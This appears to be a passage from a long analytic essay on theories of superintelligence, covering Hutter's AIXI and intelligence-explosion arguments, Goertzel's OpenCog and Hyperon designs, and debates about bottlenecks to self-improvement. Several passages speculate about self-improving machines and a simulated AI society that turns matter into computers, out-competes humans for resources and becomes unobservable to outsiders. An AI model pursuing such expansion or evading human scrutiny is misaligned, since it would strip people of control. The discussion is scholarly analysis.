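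In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in treating the agent as part of its environment. In their most extreme model, the agent is only a string of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe, and the universe can overwrite it at any moment. This model seems to include every problem of embeddedness, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

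None of these repairs produces a machine that anyone could build, but the problem is less of an obstacle for engineers than for theorists. Human brains are part of the world too, and people manage to avoid damaging their own without a theory of embedded agency. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about computers and what damages them. The problem does weaken the argument from AIXI, because closer and closer approximations of AIXI might keep its failure to model itself as part of the world.

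### Whether machines are approaching the ideal

Researchers can measure how far a real predictor falls short of the ideal one only when they know what the ideal one would do. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) set up some such cases by training neural networks on sequences generated by randomly chosen trees like those in MC-AIXI-CTW. Context-tree weighting is the ideal predictor for these sequences and is easy to compute. The larger networks came close to it, although nobody had programmed the method into them.

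They also trained networks on the outputs of random programs to approximate Solomonoff induction. They prove that a network that learned such data perfectly would approach Solomonoff's predictions as the limits on the programs' running time and length increased. In the experiments, larger networks again did better, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequences. But the programs were short, the proof assumes that training finds the best possible network, and nobody could calculate the ideal score for comparison.

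Nobody can calculate how far real text can be compressed, either. If a compressor shrinks a file to 137 kilobytes, the file's Kolmogorov complexity is at most 137 kilobytes plus the length of the decompression program. But Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable, so no method can prove in general that a much shorter description doesn't exist. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki lists the unknown minimum among the weaknesses of perplexity. If the lowest achievable log-perplexity on OpenAI's code is 0.65, the best models have made most of the possible improvement over GPT-3.5, but if it is 0.2, they have made very little of it. Perplexity also measures only prediction, and nobody has published even a rough score for a leading model on Υ, the measure of universal intelligence.

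The claim that machines are steadily approaching AIXI is therefore still an assumption. Researchers have shown that machines steadily improve, but a series of models could keep improving and still level off far short of the ideal. Similarly, in chess, people know that each new program beats the previous one from the opening position, but not how close any of them is to perfect play. They can count a program's mistakes in endings with up to seven pieces, because people have computed tables of perfect play for those endings.

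## Hutter on whether intelligence can explode or is bounded

No agent can score higher than AIXI on Υ, Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, so the theory gives intelligence an upper limit. This limit seems to rule out an intelligence explosion. Hutter examines the problem in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, his reply to Chalmers. He distinguishes an explosion (a rapid rise) from a singularity in the strict sense (an infinite rise in finite time). He also separates intelligence from computing speed, because a speed explosion may or may not raise intelligence.

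### Infinitely many doublings in four years

The argument for a singularity that Hutter finds most compelling goes back to a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years because researchers need two years of work for each doubling. Then machines that think as well as these researchers take over. After two years they double the speed of computers, and with it their own speed. The next two years' worth of work takes them one year, the next takes six months, and so on. The total time is

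2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

After *n* doublings, 4 − 4/2<sup>*n*</sup> years have passed, which is always less than four, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Exponential growth never becomes infinite in finite time, because its doubling time stays constant. Here the doubling time shrinks as speed increases, which is called hyperbolic growth. If the argument is right, Moore's law implies its own breakdown through acceleration, rather than through the slowdown people usually expect.

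The argument assumes that machines do all the research, that each doubling takes as much work as the last, and that nothing else, such as building factories or waiting for experiments, delays the process. Changing these assumptions can greatly change the result.

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Each doubling takes the same amount of work | Infinitely many doublings within 4 years |
| Each doubling takes 50% more work than the last | Infinitely many doublings within 8 years |
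| Each doubling takes twice as much work as the last | One doubling every 2 years, as before |
| Each doubling takes the same work, but 3 months of it can't go any faster | About 26 doublings in 10 years, then about 4 a year |

In the last case there is no singularity, but computers still become 67 million times as fast in ten years, compared with 32 times at the original pace. *From AGI to ASI*, which Hutter co-wrote, calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, because finite systems usually run into frictions that slow the growth into an S-shaped curve.

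Hutter also cites Robin Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years in the Palaeolithic and every 900 years after people took up farming, and has doubled every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson suggests that superhuman machines could shorten the doubling time to a month or even a week. Two past accelerations are not much to extrapolate from, and each led to a new steady rate of doubling, so they don't support infinite growth. Hutter also warns about selective data in Kurzweil's charts of accelerating progress.

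Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent a strict singularity. Some physical theories, taken alone, would allow infinite computation in a finite time, but modern physics sets severe limits. In the doubling argument, the machines would have to design, manufacture and install the twentieth generation of computers in two minutes, and the thirtieth in about a tenth of a second. Using more matter doesn't remove the problem, because nothing travels faster than light, so the volume they can reach grows at most with the cube of time.

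Hutter thinks this matters little, because today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the whole planet into "computronium", the best computer that physics allows per unit of matter, would reasonably approximate a singularity. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist sceptical of the singularity, also treats the point as a quibble in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), since many proponents argue only for exponential growth.

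### Speeding up the agent, the environment or both

The doubling argument is only about speed. In *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Hutter and two colleagues repeat Walsh's objection that a dog still won't beat a decent chess player, however much faster it thinks. To work out what speed contributes, Hutter considers the agent and its environment separately.

If the agent speeds up but its environment doesn't, it can think longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions. But it also gets less new information per hour of its own time. A doctor who thinks a thousand times as fast as her colleagues will wait nearly three years, as she experiences it, for a test result that takes a day. She can spend the time considering every possible diagnosis, but eventually there may be nothing more to learn from the information she has.

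Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing down the agent. The agent gets more information for each decision and less time to think about it. In Hutter's example, a person with very slow colleagues would get more done if the colleagues worked faster. The extra speed stops helping once their replies arrive faster than the person can read them.

If an agent and its environment speed up equally, their interaction stays the same and only takes less time on an outside clock. The inhabitants of a simulated world wouldn't notice the whole simulation speeding up unless they could see the outside world, which would appear to slow down. If the speed grew hyperbolically, an infinite future for them would fit into a finite time outside, and the outside world would seem to come to a halt. Hutter notes that this is the reverse of falling into a black hole, where an astronaut crosses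 the edge in a finite time by her own watch but a distant observer never sees her get there.

Extra speed also does little for an agent whose methods can't use it. Some search and planning programs find perfect solutions given enough time, but in more realistic situations, especially those that require learning, many programs stop improving before they reach the best possible result.

### What insiders can achieve

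Hutter's default scenario is a society of software minds in a simulated world, perhaps starting with scanned human brains. He calls its members insiders and ordinary humans outsiders.

If the insiders' computing resources are fixed, they would still develop new ideas, art and fashions, but Hutter thinks an intelligence explosion would be implausible, even if they kept improving their algorithms. He offers little argument for this. Fixed memory does limit improvement, because a computer can then hold only finitely many programs, and one of them must be the best on any given measure. But that program might still be far more intelligent than a human, because a better method can achieve far more on the same hardware, as algebra does in the lamp puzzle.

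Algorithms have also improved quickly in practice. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year over the past decade. Ten years at that rate is equivalent to having about 59,000 times as much hardware. Progress would probably be slower on fixed hardware, because researchers made these gains while growing computing resources let them run larger experiments. Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, takes a position between the two. He considers self-improving software practical already, but expects full self-improvement to require self-improving hardware too. Hutter seems right that fixed hardware rules out unlimited growth in intelligence, but it may well allow a rise far beyond the human level.

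If the insiders use extra computing power only to add more people, no individual becomes more intelligent. The society as a whole might, since ant colonies and beehives seem more intelligent than single ants and bees. Hutter doubts that adding people would make a society more intelligent indefinitely, and he sees no clear connection between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent it is.

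### What outsiders can see

A society running on ever faster computers would soon become hard for outsiders to follow. Hutter supposes that they could record it and study the recordings in slow motion for a while, falling further behind until their equipment could no longer keep up. The insiders would also have good reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. Eventually, outsiders would see only an interesting physical process, somewhat like a black hole from a safe distance. Hutter asks in what sense intelligence has exploded if insiders notice nothing, because their world speeds up with them, and outsiders see only noise. He compares this to asking whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it.

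Hanson ranked Hutter's article the best of the replies to Chalmers apart from his own, but he objects that there would be no sharp point at which understanding becomes impossible. In *Hutter on Singularity*, on Overcoming Bias, he points out that foragers found farming societies harder to understand the faster those societies changed, and farmers had the same trouble with industrial cities, but neither group reached such a point.

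Outsiders also don't need to follow the insiders' thoughts to judge their results. They can ask for the prime factors of a huge number and check the answer by multiplying, or ask for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and run a proof-checker on it. A society that took an afternoon to solve problems that people had worked on for centuries would have greatly surpassed them in those fields, even if its members felt no different. Hutter grants that insiders might slow down to give outsiders as much information as they can digest, which would be enough for such tests. So the explosion is unobservable only if the insiders stop communicating or have nothing to offer that outsiders can check.

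All this assumes what Hutter calls an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes a better and better computer. In an outward explosion, the society turns more and more matter into computers. Outsiders would certainly notice, because they would be competing with the society for resources, and Hutter expects them to lose. Hanson is less sure that they would lose quickly, because much farmland has remained farmland through many doublings of the industrial economy.

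### Games with a perfect strategy

Hutter illustrates an upper limit on intelligence by imagining a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe games. Some strategies never lose, and nothing can play better than that. Programs can learn one by playing against themselves, and most people can learn one too. In this world, faster computers could never produce an intelligence explosion, and a person who knew such a strategy would already be at the limit.

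Chess also has a perfect strategy, but in practice players can keep improving without ever reaching it. Υ is similar because computable agents can approach AIXI's score but never reach it.

Whether a bounded score can explode depends partly on the scale. Suppose that perfect chess counts as an intelligence of *I* = 1, and that at each time *t* before 1 the best program has an intelligence of *t*. Its score then rises steadily towards 1. Rescaling the score to 1/(1 − *I*) gives 2 when *I* is 0.5, 10 when *I* is 0.9 and 1,000 when *I* is 0.999, and the new score goes to infinity as *t* approaches 1. This is a mathematical singularity, even though the programs play the same chess as before. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, because the program at time *t* + 0.001 is only slightly more intelligent than the one at time *t*.

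That depends on the task, though. Suppose a machine gets a share *I* of its steps right, its mistakes are independent, and it never corrects them. Then it makes one mistake every 1/(1 − *I*) steps on average, and this number matters a great deal in long tasks.

| *I* | 1/(1 − *I*) | Chance of 10 steps without a mistake | Chance of 10,000 steps without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | Practically zero |
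| 0.99 | 100 | 90% | Practically zero |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 99% | 0.0045% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 37% |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 99.99% | 90% |

Going from 0.999 to 0.99999 hardly affects the short task, but it changes the long one from almost certain failure to probable success. Hutter suggests that small differences in Υ near its upper limit could also have large practical effects. In a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead might decide which of them survives or gains power.

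### How far people are from the limit

An upper limit on intelligence prevents superintelligence only if people are already close to that limit. Nothing can travel faster than light, but the best sprinters run at about one 24-millionth of that speed, so the limit never stopped people from building vehicles faster than themselves.

Hutter sees no good argument that humans are near the limit of the intelligence that biology could produce, let alone software. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs are more intelligent than worms, and the difference in each case is not just speed. Extrapolating from this, he finds it plausible that machines could outperform people on an even wider range of problems.

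Hutter doubts that humans are already nearly as good as possible at achieving their goals, but he can't rule it out. Behaviour that people once called irrational has often turned out to make sense as a way of reaching some other goal. If humans are near the limit, machines with enormous computing power, but no faster flow of information in and out than ours, would be more intelligent than us but not incomprehensibly so.

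The argument about hidden goals is weak because one can find a goal to fit any behaviour. Even a stone is perfect at the goal of lying still. Υ doesn't settle the matter either, because its scores depend on the reference machine. A fairer test uses goals that people state in advance, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis. The machine-assisted proof shows that unaided humans had not been close to optimal at reaching that goal.

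Hutter's point about the flow of information is harder to dismiss. A mathematician needs almost no new observations, but a doctor or an investor often lacks the facts that would settle a question. More intelligence then helps only if it extracts more from the available facts or finds better ways to collect new ones. It is much less clear how far a superintelligence could surpass people in such fields.

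### Hutter's predictions and later statements

In 2012 Hutter predicted that this century may see a technological explosion that deserves to be called a singularity. In the default scenario, the insiders' computing resources grow hyperbolically, which brings a speed explosion but not necessarily an intelligence explosion. He also expected competition for computing resources to favour increasingly intelligent agents, until the society consisted of agents as close to AIXI as their resources allowed.

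The speed explosion follows almost by definition from the assumption about computing resources. The prediction about competition is more doubtful, because competition rewards whatever helps an agent survive and spread. Hutter observes that bacteria are quite successful at this without being very intelligent.

Hutter's caution about an intelligence explosion is reasonable, but it doesn't count for much against the possibility of superintelligence. Machines could greatly surpass people through decades of gradual improvement rather than an explosion. They could also do so without anyone experiencing it as an explosion, and even if intelligence has an upper limit.

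AI researchers as a group have been undecided about the explosion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked how likely it is that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years. The median answer was 41–60%, the same as in 2016. In Hutter's terms, this would be a technological explosion, and a respondent could think one likely while doubting that any machine would think better than a person. The survey predates the rapid progress of 2026.

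Hutter has kept the core of the theory. The abstract for a seminar in November 2025, published by the Australian machine-learning institute AIML (2025), again advertised a formal measure of intelligence that AIXI maximises, and described the theory as reducing all conceptual problems of AI to computational ones.

The larger change came with *From AGI to ASI* in 2026. It has fourteen authors, so it may not match Hutter's own views in every detail. They consider it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems. They call a system superintelligent only if it outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and is at least about ten times as fast.

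The report's definition of superintelligence includes speed, which Hutter had carefully separated from intelligence in 2012, and it allows groups of systems to qualify. The report argues that even if each system stayed at the human level, it would be hard to deny that millions or billions of much faster copies amounted to superintelligence. Under this definition, a speed explosion could be nearly sufficient, provided that the copies could work together well. The report is still cautious about an intelligence explosion. Self-improvement might fizzle out quickly or lead to hyperbolic growth, and the report can't rule out either.

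In 2012, Hutter left open whether progress in AI came mainly from hardware or from software. He reasoned that if it came mainly from hardware, and if speed isn't intelligence, human-level AI might still be far away. According to *From AGI to ASI*, computation per dollar grows about 1.5-fold each year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Together these make effective computing power grow about 11-fold a year. Better algorithms account for slightly less than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale, and chips are only part of the rest, so progress has not come mainly from faster chips.

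*Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now estimates that an intelligence explosion will start in 2027. Hutter's prediction allows until 2100, so it could still come true if that estimate is decades too early. His picture of a closed society of simulated people has held up less well so far, because the leading AI systems of 2026 work on problems that outsiders give them, such as writing software and proving theorems, and the outsiders can check many of the answers.

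## Goertzel's case that general intelligence can be engineered

Goertzel, who has been building AI systems since the 1990s, starts from limited hardware and asks what a mind running on it would need, whereas Hutter starts from a perfect agent and asks how close a real machine could come to it. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) recounts how he spread the term "artificial general intelligence" by using it as the title of a 2005 book, though the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. His case that machines can greatly surpass people has a short part about physics and a much longer part about design.

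### The argument from physics

In his 2015 essay on Bostrom's book, Goertzel writes that human brains appear to be nowhere near the most intelligent arrangement of matter and energy that known physics allows. He agrees with the AI researcher Hugo de Garis that people who expect AI to only modestly exceed human intelligence underestimate how much further it could go. De Garis points out that a brain uses very little of the computing power its matter could in principle provide. The physical limits on computing support this claim, but using more of that power wouldn't necessarily produce more intelligence.

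A better reason to agree with Goertzel is that humans began to do science very soon, in evolutionary terms, after their brains became capable of it. Their minds are therefore probably closer to the minimum needed for science than to the best possible. Goertzel adds that humans are unlikely to be optimal even for the goals and surroundings that evolution adapted them to.

Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023), in *OpenCog Hyperon*, name some things that software could do and brains can't. A program can connect directly to an algebra system, search its whole memory for patterns, and translate a learned skill into explicit statements, whereas a cyclist can't state the procedure that keeps her upright. These examples are more useful than the general point about matter because they show how a machine might outperform a brain.

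The general point also fits poorly with Goertzel's remark in the same essay that claims about what is possible in principle are "not generally of much direct interest". The best arrangement of matter for thinking might be one that nobody could ever find, so his case has to depend mostly on his designs.

### Why limited hardware might need several methods

AIXI shows that one method is enough when computation is unlimited, but Goertzel denies that engineers can learn much from this. He argued about it with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, which studied the safety of advanced AI, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). They disagree about theorems that single out probability theory as the right way to reason under uncertainty. One of these, Cox's theorem, assumes that a reasoner reaches the same estimate by every route. Someone estimating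 the number of beans in a jar might get 900 from its weight and 1,200 from its volume. An ideal reasoner would already have reconciled these estimates with each other and with those from every other route. Goertzel says that only a mind with arbitrarily much computing power could do this, and that the theorems therefore don't apply to real minds.

Muehlhauser replied that finite minds can still approximate the ideal. To give an AI the most accurate possible picture of reality, he would use computable approximations of Solomonoff induction and Bayesian decision theory, which chooses actions by their expected value.

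Both of them have a point, since people can use an ideal to judge which of two answers is better without knowing how to compute either. Goertzel's colleague Nil Geisweiller once told him that his design was essentially an approximate Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's idealised program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. According to Goertzel and colleagues, Goertzel agreed but found this faint praise. Finding an approximation that handles the tasks people care about, on hardware they can afford, is the same problem as engineering general intelligence.

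One can reconstruct his argument for combining methods like this:

1. A machine with limited resources can't be good at learning everything, so it has to favour the problems it is likely to meet.
2. People's problems are of several kinds, such as recalling events, drawing conclusions, learning skills and recognising objects.
3. A method that suits one kind of problem often does badly on another.
4. So a machine as versatile as a person needs several methods that can share their work.
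5. Engineers know enough about these methods to build and connect them.

The first three steps are hard to deny, but the fourth is ambiguous. A single training procedure can produce a network that contains many different mechanisms, some for recalling facts and others for arithmetic, without anyone designing them separately. The finished machine would then use several methods, but engineers would have to supply only one. Deep learning researchers are largely betting on this possibility, while Goertzel designs his systems so that they don't rely on it.

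### Measuring intelligence in likely worlds

In 2010 Goertzel gave the first step a mathematical form by adapting Legg and Hutter's measure Υ. Instead of giving simpler environments more weight, his measure gives more weight to the environments and goals that an agent is likely to face. Leaving out the time allowed for each goal, an agent *π* scores

Π(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*,*g*</sub> *ν*(*μ*) *γ*(*g*, *μ*) *V*<sub>*μ*,*g*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

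where *ν*(*μ*) is the probability of environment *μ*, *γ*(*g*, *μ*) is the weight of goal *g* in that environment, and *V* measures how well the agent achieves the goal there.

Suppose that a cleaning robot scores 0.8 in houses and 0.1 on ships, and that a rival scores 0.5 in both. If 90% of the work is in houses, the first robot's weighted average is 0.73 and the rival's is 0.5. If the work is evenly divided, the first robot's average falls to 0.45 and the rival ranks higher. The ranking depends on the weights, much as Υ depends on a reference machine, but people can estimate how common houses and ships are, and nobody knows how to identify the right reference machine.

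A second version divides each achievement by the computation used to reach it. An agent that scores 0.9 with 1,000 units of computation gets 0.0009, while one that scores 0.6 with 100 units gets 0.006. This reflects Goertzel's concern with limited resources, but a tiny program that scores 0.01 with one unit beats both, and a superintelligence that fills a data centre could rank below an insect. The highest score achievable with a fixed amount of computation would be a more useful measure of what people can build.

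Goertzel also defined a measure of breadth, based on how evenly an agent's success is spread across environments. An agent that succeeds in only one environment has a breadth of zero, and one that succeeds equally in eight has a breadth of three bits. The measure distinguishes a chess program from a general agent with the same total score.

### How two stuck methods can help each other

Goertzel calls the cooperation between methods cognitive synergy. When one method stops making progress, it translates its unfinished problem into a form another can work on. Goertzel and colleagues describe such an exchange between logical inference, which derives new statements from known ones, and evolutionary program learning, which mutates and recombines small programs and keeps those that perform best.

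In an invented example, a delivery robot has to decide whether to take a parcel to the back door of a shop. It knows it should do so if the door is unlocked, but it can't test the door from the street. It remembers 15 earlier visits, with 30 yes-or-no facts about each, such as whether the lights were on. The door is in fact unlocked when the lights are on and the van is in the yard, except on holidays. The robot has time to test 10,000 candidate rules.

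- Inference alone fails. The robot knows no rule that connects anything it can see with the lock, so the chain of reasoning stops.
- Evolutionary learning alone will probably fail. There are 4,060 ways to choose three facts out of 30, and 256 possible rules for each choice, or about a million candidates in all. The robot can test only 1% of them. Even if it could test them all, about 32 would match all 15 visits by luck if the lock were random.
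- Together they can succeed. Inference works out that staff lock and unlock the door, so only the six facts that bear on whether staff are present should matter. That leaves 20 choices of three facts and 5,120 rules, and the robot can test them all. The expected number of lucky matches falls to about 0.16. Learning returns the best rule, and inference uses it to finish the chain.

The exchange can also fail. If inference wrongly rules out holidays as irrelevant, learning will never find the full rule, however long it runs. Learning also can't find the rule without records of earlier visits.

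The designers' tables cover eight processes and describe how one should help another in 46 of the 56 possible pairings. They mark the other ten as having no significant direct help. This is a detailed hypothesis, and researchers can test each entry by switching off the helping process and measuring how much the other gets worse. But the tables aren't evidence that the eight processes together will produce general intelligence.

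### From Webmind to Hyperon

Goertzel's designs changed several times before they reached their 2023 form.

| System | When | What was new | What went wrong or remained to be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webmind | Late 1990s | Many pattern-recognising agents spread over the internet | The computing infrastructure of the time was inadequate |
| Novamente | Before 2008 | One shared store of knowledge, on which all processes work | Only limited practical uses |
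| OpenCog | From 2008 | Much of Novamente released as open-source software | Slow, hard to use, and never attracted a large community |
| Hyperon | From about 2020 | An almost complete redesign with its own programming language | Still at an early stage of development in 2023 |

Goertzel and his colleagues want to use this software to run a human-like mind based on CogPrime, a design from 2012. Its central component is the Atomspace, a network of nodes and links that serves as a shared memory. A link can join any number of nodes and can also point to another link. To store "Anna doubts that the door is locked", the system can link Anna to the link between the door and being locked. In Hyperon, programs are also part of this network, so the system can reason about its own programs and rewrite them.

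Logical inference in CogPrime deals with uncertain statements. Suppose that 80% of a café's customers are students, and that 90% of students cycle but only 30% of other people do. If the customers are typical of both groups, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%, of them cycle. Choosing which conclusions to draw is the hard part. If there are 20 possible inferences at every step, there are about 10 trillion possible chains of ten steps.

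Attention allocation is supposed to reduce that number. Every item in the Atomspace has a short-term and a long-term importance, which the system treats as currencies. Items that help with current goals gain importance and pass some of it on to related items. Items above a threshold form the working memory. If this leaves only three promising inferences at each step, the ten-step chain has about 59,000 versions, which a computer can search almost instantly. But at any step, the right inference may be among the 17 excluded.

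Alexey Potapov, one of Hyperon's main developers, argues that the parts of a general intelligence need a shared memory with a common representation of the situation. Suppose someone asks a language model to play chess on two boards at once and always move the same type of piece on both. The model can pass each position to a chess program, but if the program returns only its best move for each board, the model can't coordinate the two games. This example doesn't show that a shared memory is necessary, because many chess programs can score every legal move. A language model that writes code could use those scores to choose the best pair of moves with matching pieces. It would need more information from the chess program, but not a shared memory of the whole world.

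The plan for going beyond the human level also relies on the system's access to its own programs. In Goertzel's GOLEM scheme, one part of the machine acts in the world while another searches for better versions of the first. The machine tests each new version before installing it and can restore the old one if the change does harm. Goertzel and colleagues think that once Hyperon reaches the human level, it will almost inevitably rise far above it. Goertzel and Loosemore had defended this view earlier.

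Geisweiller sees a difficulty with such self-improvement. A program can learn which lines of reasoning tend to succeed by studying its past successes and failures, but it has no successes to study until it has proved that some change to itself would help. Geisweiller suggests starting with easy changes, such as adjusting a single setting, and hopes that reasoning skills learned on other problems will carry over, though nobody has shown how far they would.

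### Intelligence without a fixed goal

Goertzel designs systems that pursue goals, but he doubts that intelligence is fundamentally the pursuit of goals. He prefers the idea of "open-ended intelligence", which David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas proposed in 2015. They describe it as a process in which many interacting parts reach higher and higher levels of coordination, without any goal set in advance. Their examples include evolution, the growth of brains, and beehives.

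Goertzel grants that one can probably describe any finite system as maximising something. He compares such descriptions to the circles that ancient astronomers kept adding to save their Earth-centred model. People's goals change constantly, and a child becomes interested in different things as she grows up, rather than only getting better at achieving what she wanted when she was five. On this view, a machine that keeps its original goals forever can't develop the way a child does, however much reward it earns.

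This is a fair description of people, but it doesn't show that reward is the wrong basis for building intelligent machines. Programs that maximise a score became superhuman at chess and Go. Language models became much better at reasoning when developers rewarded them for correct answers. Goertzel still uses "achieving complex goals in complex environments" as his working definition, and says that OpenCog is far more goal-driven than any human. Its first goals could help it develop until it outgrows them.

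Open-ended intelligence is also hard to measure. Weinbaum and Veitas find it in slime moulds, and Goertzel has admitted that the idea is partly impressionistic. The concept therefore gives no clear way to tell when a machine has surpassed people. Definitions based on performance, like Bostrom's, avoid this problem.

In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel feels that reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would be a stupid goal, even for a system very good at achieving it. Muehlhauser answers that the goal is stupid only by the standard of other goals, and correctly points out that neither of their definitions of intelligence counts against it. Goertzel admits that he can't yet say what a better definition would be.

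### What the systems have done

The published results are modest relative to the project's ambitions. Novamente's practical uses were mostly in language processing and signal analysis. OpenCog handled some aspects of meaning and memory in the dialogue system of Grace, a humanoid robot for elder care. Researchers used the Atomspace to reason about time while controlling simple agents in Minecraft, and in August 2023 one of them built a prototype that played Pong. Related biology projects used early Hyperon components to analyse data from long-lived flies.

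None of this shows several methods working together to produce general intelligence. Goertzel and colleagues acknowledge that the Hyperon systems of 2023 lacked many aspects of general intelligence seen in ordinary one-year-olds. They also call it unfair to compare current language models with what they expect Hyperon to do in the future.

Scale may explain part of the gap. In one test, a version of the Atomspace on five servers held 300 million items. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, 50,000 times as many. An item in a knowledge network may hold more information than a token, but Potapov lists matching the amount of information in language models as one of Hyperon's two main challenges. The other is brittleness, the tendency of hand-written symbols and rules to fail when circumstances change. Because of the difference in scale, the modest results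 don't show what the design could do with comparable resources. But scale can't explain everything, because the project has not produced a striking result even at small scale since the late 1990s.

Goertzel's forecasts have a mixed record.

| Year | Forecast | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Human-level AI in one to two decades | Open until 2035 |
| 2015 | A gap of much less than 16 years between human-level AI and a singularity | Can't be tested yet |
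| 2023 | Human-level AI plausible within 3 to 10 years | Open until 2033 |
| 2023 | No variation on today's language-model architecture will reason at the level of PhD research | Wrong, at least in mathematics |

In 2015 Goertzel knew he was more optimistic than most, and he cited surveys in which experts' average date for human-level AI was around the middle of the century. The progress of 2026 makes his dates look more reasonable than they did in 2015. If language models reach human level before 2033, he will have been right about the date but wrong about the kind of system, because his 2023 forecast was based on a large Hyperon system learning from many applications.

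### What Goertzel expected of language models

In September 2023, Goertzel argued that improving language models step by step was not a viable way to reach human-level AI with any realistic amount of computing power. He thought the models could still be useful parts of a larger system. He counted a machine as human-level only if it was at least as good as people in every major aspect of human intelligence.

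He based much of this on the models' weakness at long arguments, where one step of plausible nonsense probably makes everything after it useless. At the time, the models scored no more than 36% on SciBench, a collection of university-level science problems, even with help from other software. It felt "very intuitively clear" to him that no variation on transformers, the type of neural network behind these models, would manage such reasoning at the level of PhD research.

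Three years later, language models were solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Goertzel's forecast seems to apply to these models. He excluded systems with radically new architectures or learning methods, but he explicitly counted a language model that directs calculators and other tools, and he listed long-term memory and better use of tools among the modest improvements he expected. The best-known changes since 2023 are training models to reason for longer and letting them use more tools, which hardly make them a new kind of system by his definitions. This is difficult to confirm, because the leading companies publish little about how their models work inside.

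His argument about errors failed because models can catch some of their own mistakes. If a proof has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, the whole proof is right only 8% of the time without checking. If a reliable checker lets the model try each step up to three times, the figure rises to more than 99%, provided the attempts are independent. Goertzel's own paper reports that models' scores on a set of mathematics problems rose from 54% to 84% when they wrote programs to verify their answers. He considered such methods promising for practical applications but not for real work in science.

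He also called language models "closed-scope" systems, limited to the kinds of tasks people had already described on the internet. Solving an open problem in mathematics is a strong counterexample, because nobody had put a solution online for the models to copy. A defender of his claim could say that the models combined known techniques, but human mathematicians do that too.

The broader claim, that language models alone won't reach the human level in everything, is still open. Leading models in 2026 were much weaker at vision than at mathematics. Goertzel also listed shortcomings that mathematics problems don't test, such as the models' lack of lifelong memory of their experiences and of goals that develop over time. But he had wrongly expected multi-step reasoning to be one of the main barriers, which should also make us less confident that the remaining weaknesses are permanent.

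Some of the most important proofs of 2026 fit Goertzel's ideas rather well, because they combined a language model with a symbolic program, the proof-checker. The model suggests steps that it can't guarantee are correct, and the checker, which can't come up with a proof itself, verifies them. This is a simple form of cognitive synergy. However, it doesn't require an Atomspace, and it puts the language model at the centre of the system, which Goertzel thought was the wrong place for it.

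### One design and the claim that some design works

The claim that people can engineer general intelligence is true if at least one design works, so a particular design's failure to take the lead can't refute it. Samuel Langley's aeroplane fell into the Potomac River in December 1903, nine days before the Wright brothers flew, and his failure didn't show that powered flight was impossible. Goertzel and colleagues don't claim that Hyperon is the only workable approach.

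The success of language models supports the claim that general intelligence can be engineered, even though Goertzel considered that kind of system inadequate. In 2015 he wrote that nobody had shown how a system without built-in symbols could produce abstract reasoning or complex language. He conceded the point about language in 2023, and AI's mathematical results in 2026 have since settled the point about reasoning. Engineers now have less reason to think that general intelligence depends on getting one intricate architecture right.

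The fifth step of Goertzel's case, that engineers understand the necessary methods well enough to assemble a mind from them, is the one that has weakened. Nobody has yet built a mind this way, and the most capable machines learned most of what they do from data. A fair test would give a design like CogPrime as much computing power and data as a leading language model. If the combined methods then did no better than the best of them alone, that would count heavily against cognitive synergy, but people could still reach superintelligence by training machines on data.

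## Whether bottlenecks would stop the rise from human level to far beyond it

A machine with human-level intelligence might never get much further, whether it was built from a design like CogPrime or trained on data. In January 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg posted a list of possible obstacles: economic growth, investment, the need for experiments, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and speed-of-light delays. Loosemore and Goertzel replied with *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*. They merge growth with investment, add the possibility that intelligence needs quantum computing, and argue that none of the resulting seven obstacles would stop a rise from 1H to 100H or 1,000H.

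Loosemore and Goertzel set aside whether anyone can build a human-level machine, and assume one that understands its own design. They say the intelligence explosion starts when a sufficiently able machine "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory". A machine that could only do housework wouldn't be enough.

They don't require the explosion to be fast. They consider cases in which the first machine takes two months or five years to double its intelligence. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings, so at a steady rate it would take 20 months in the first case and 50 years in the second. They would call even a century-long climb an explosion of sorts. Their thesis is therefore close to the claim that human-level AI can lead to superintelligence, however long it takes.

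### Whether the machine has to understand itself

Peter Bishop, a professional futurist, disputed the starting assumption in a response printed with the 2012 version of Loosemore and Goertzel's article. He argued that humans don't understand their own design and might create an intelligent machine without understanding its design either. If the machine were a neural network, it would have no readable program that explained its judgments. It might then understand itself no better than people understand themselves.

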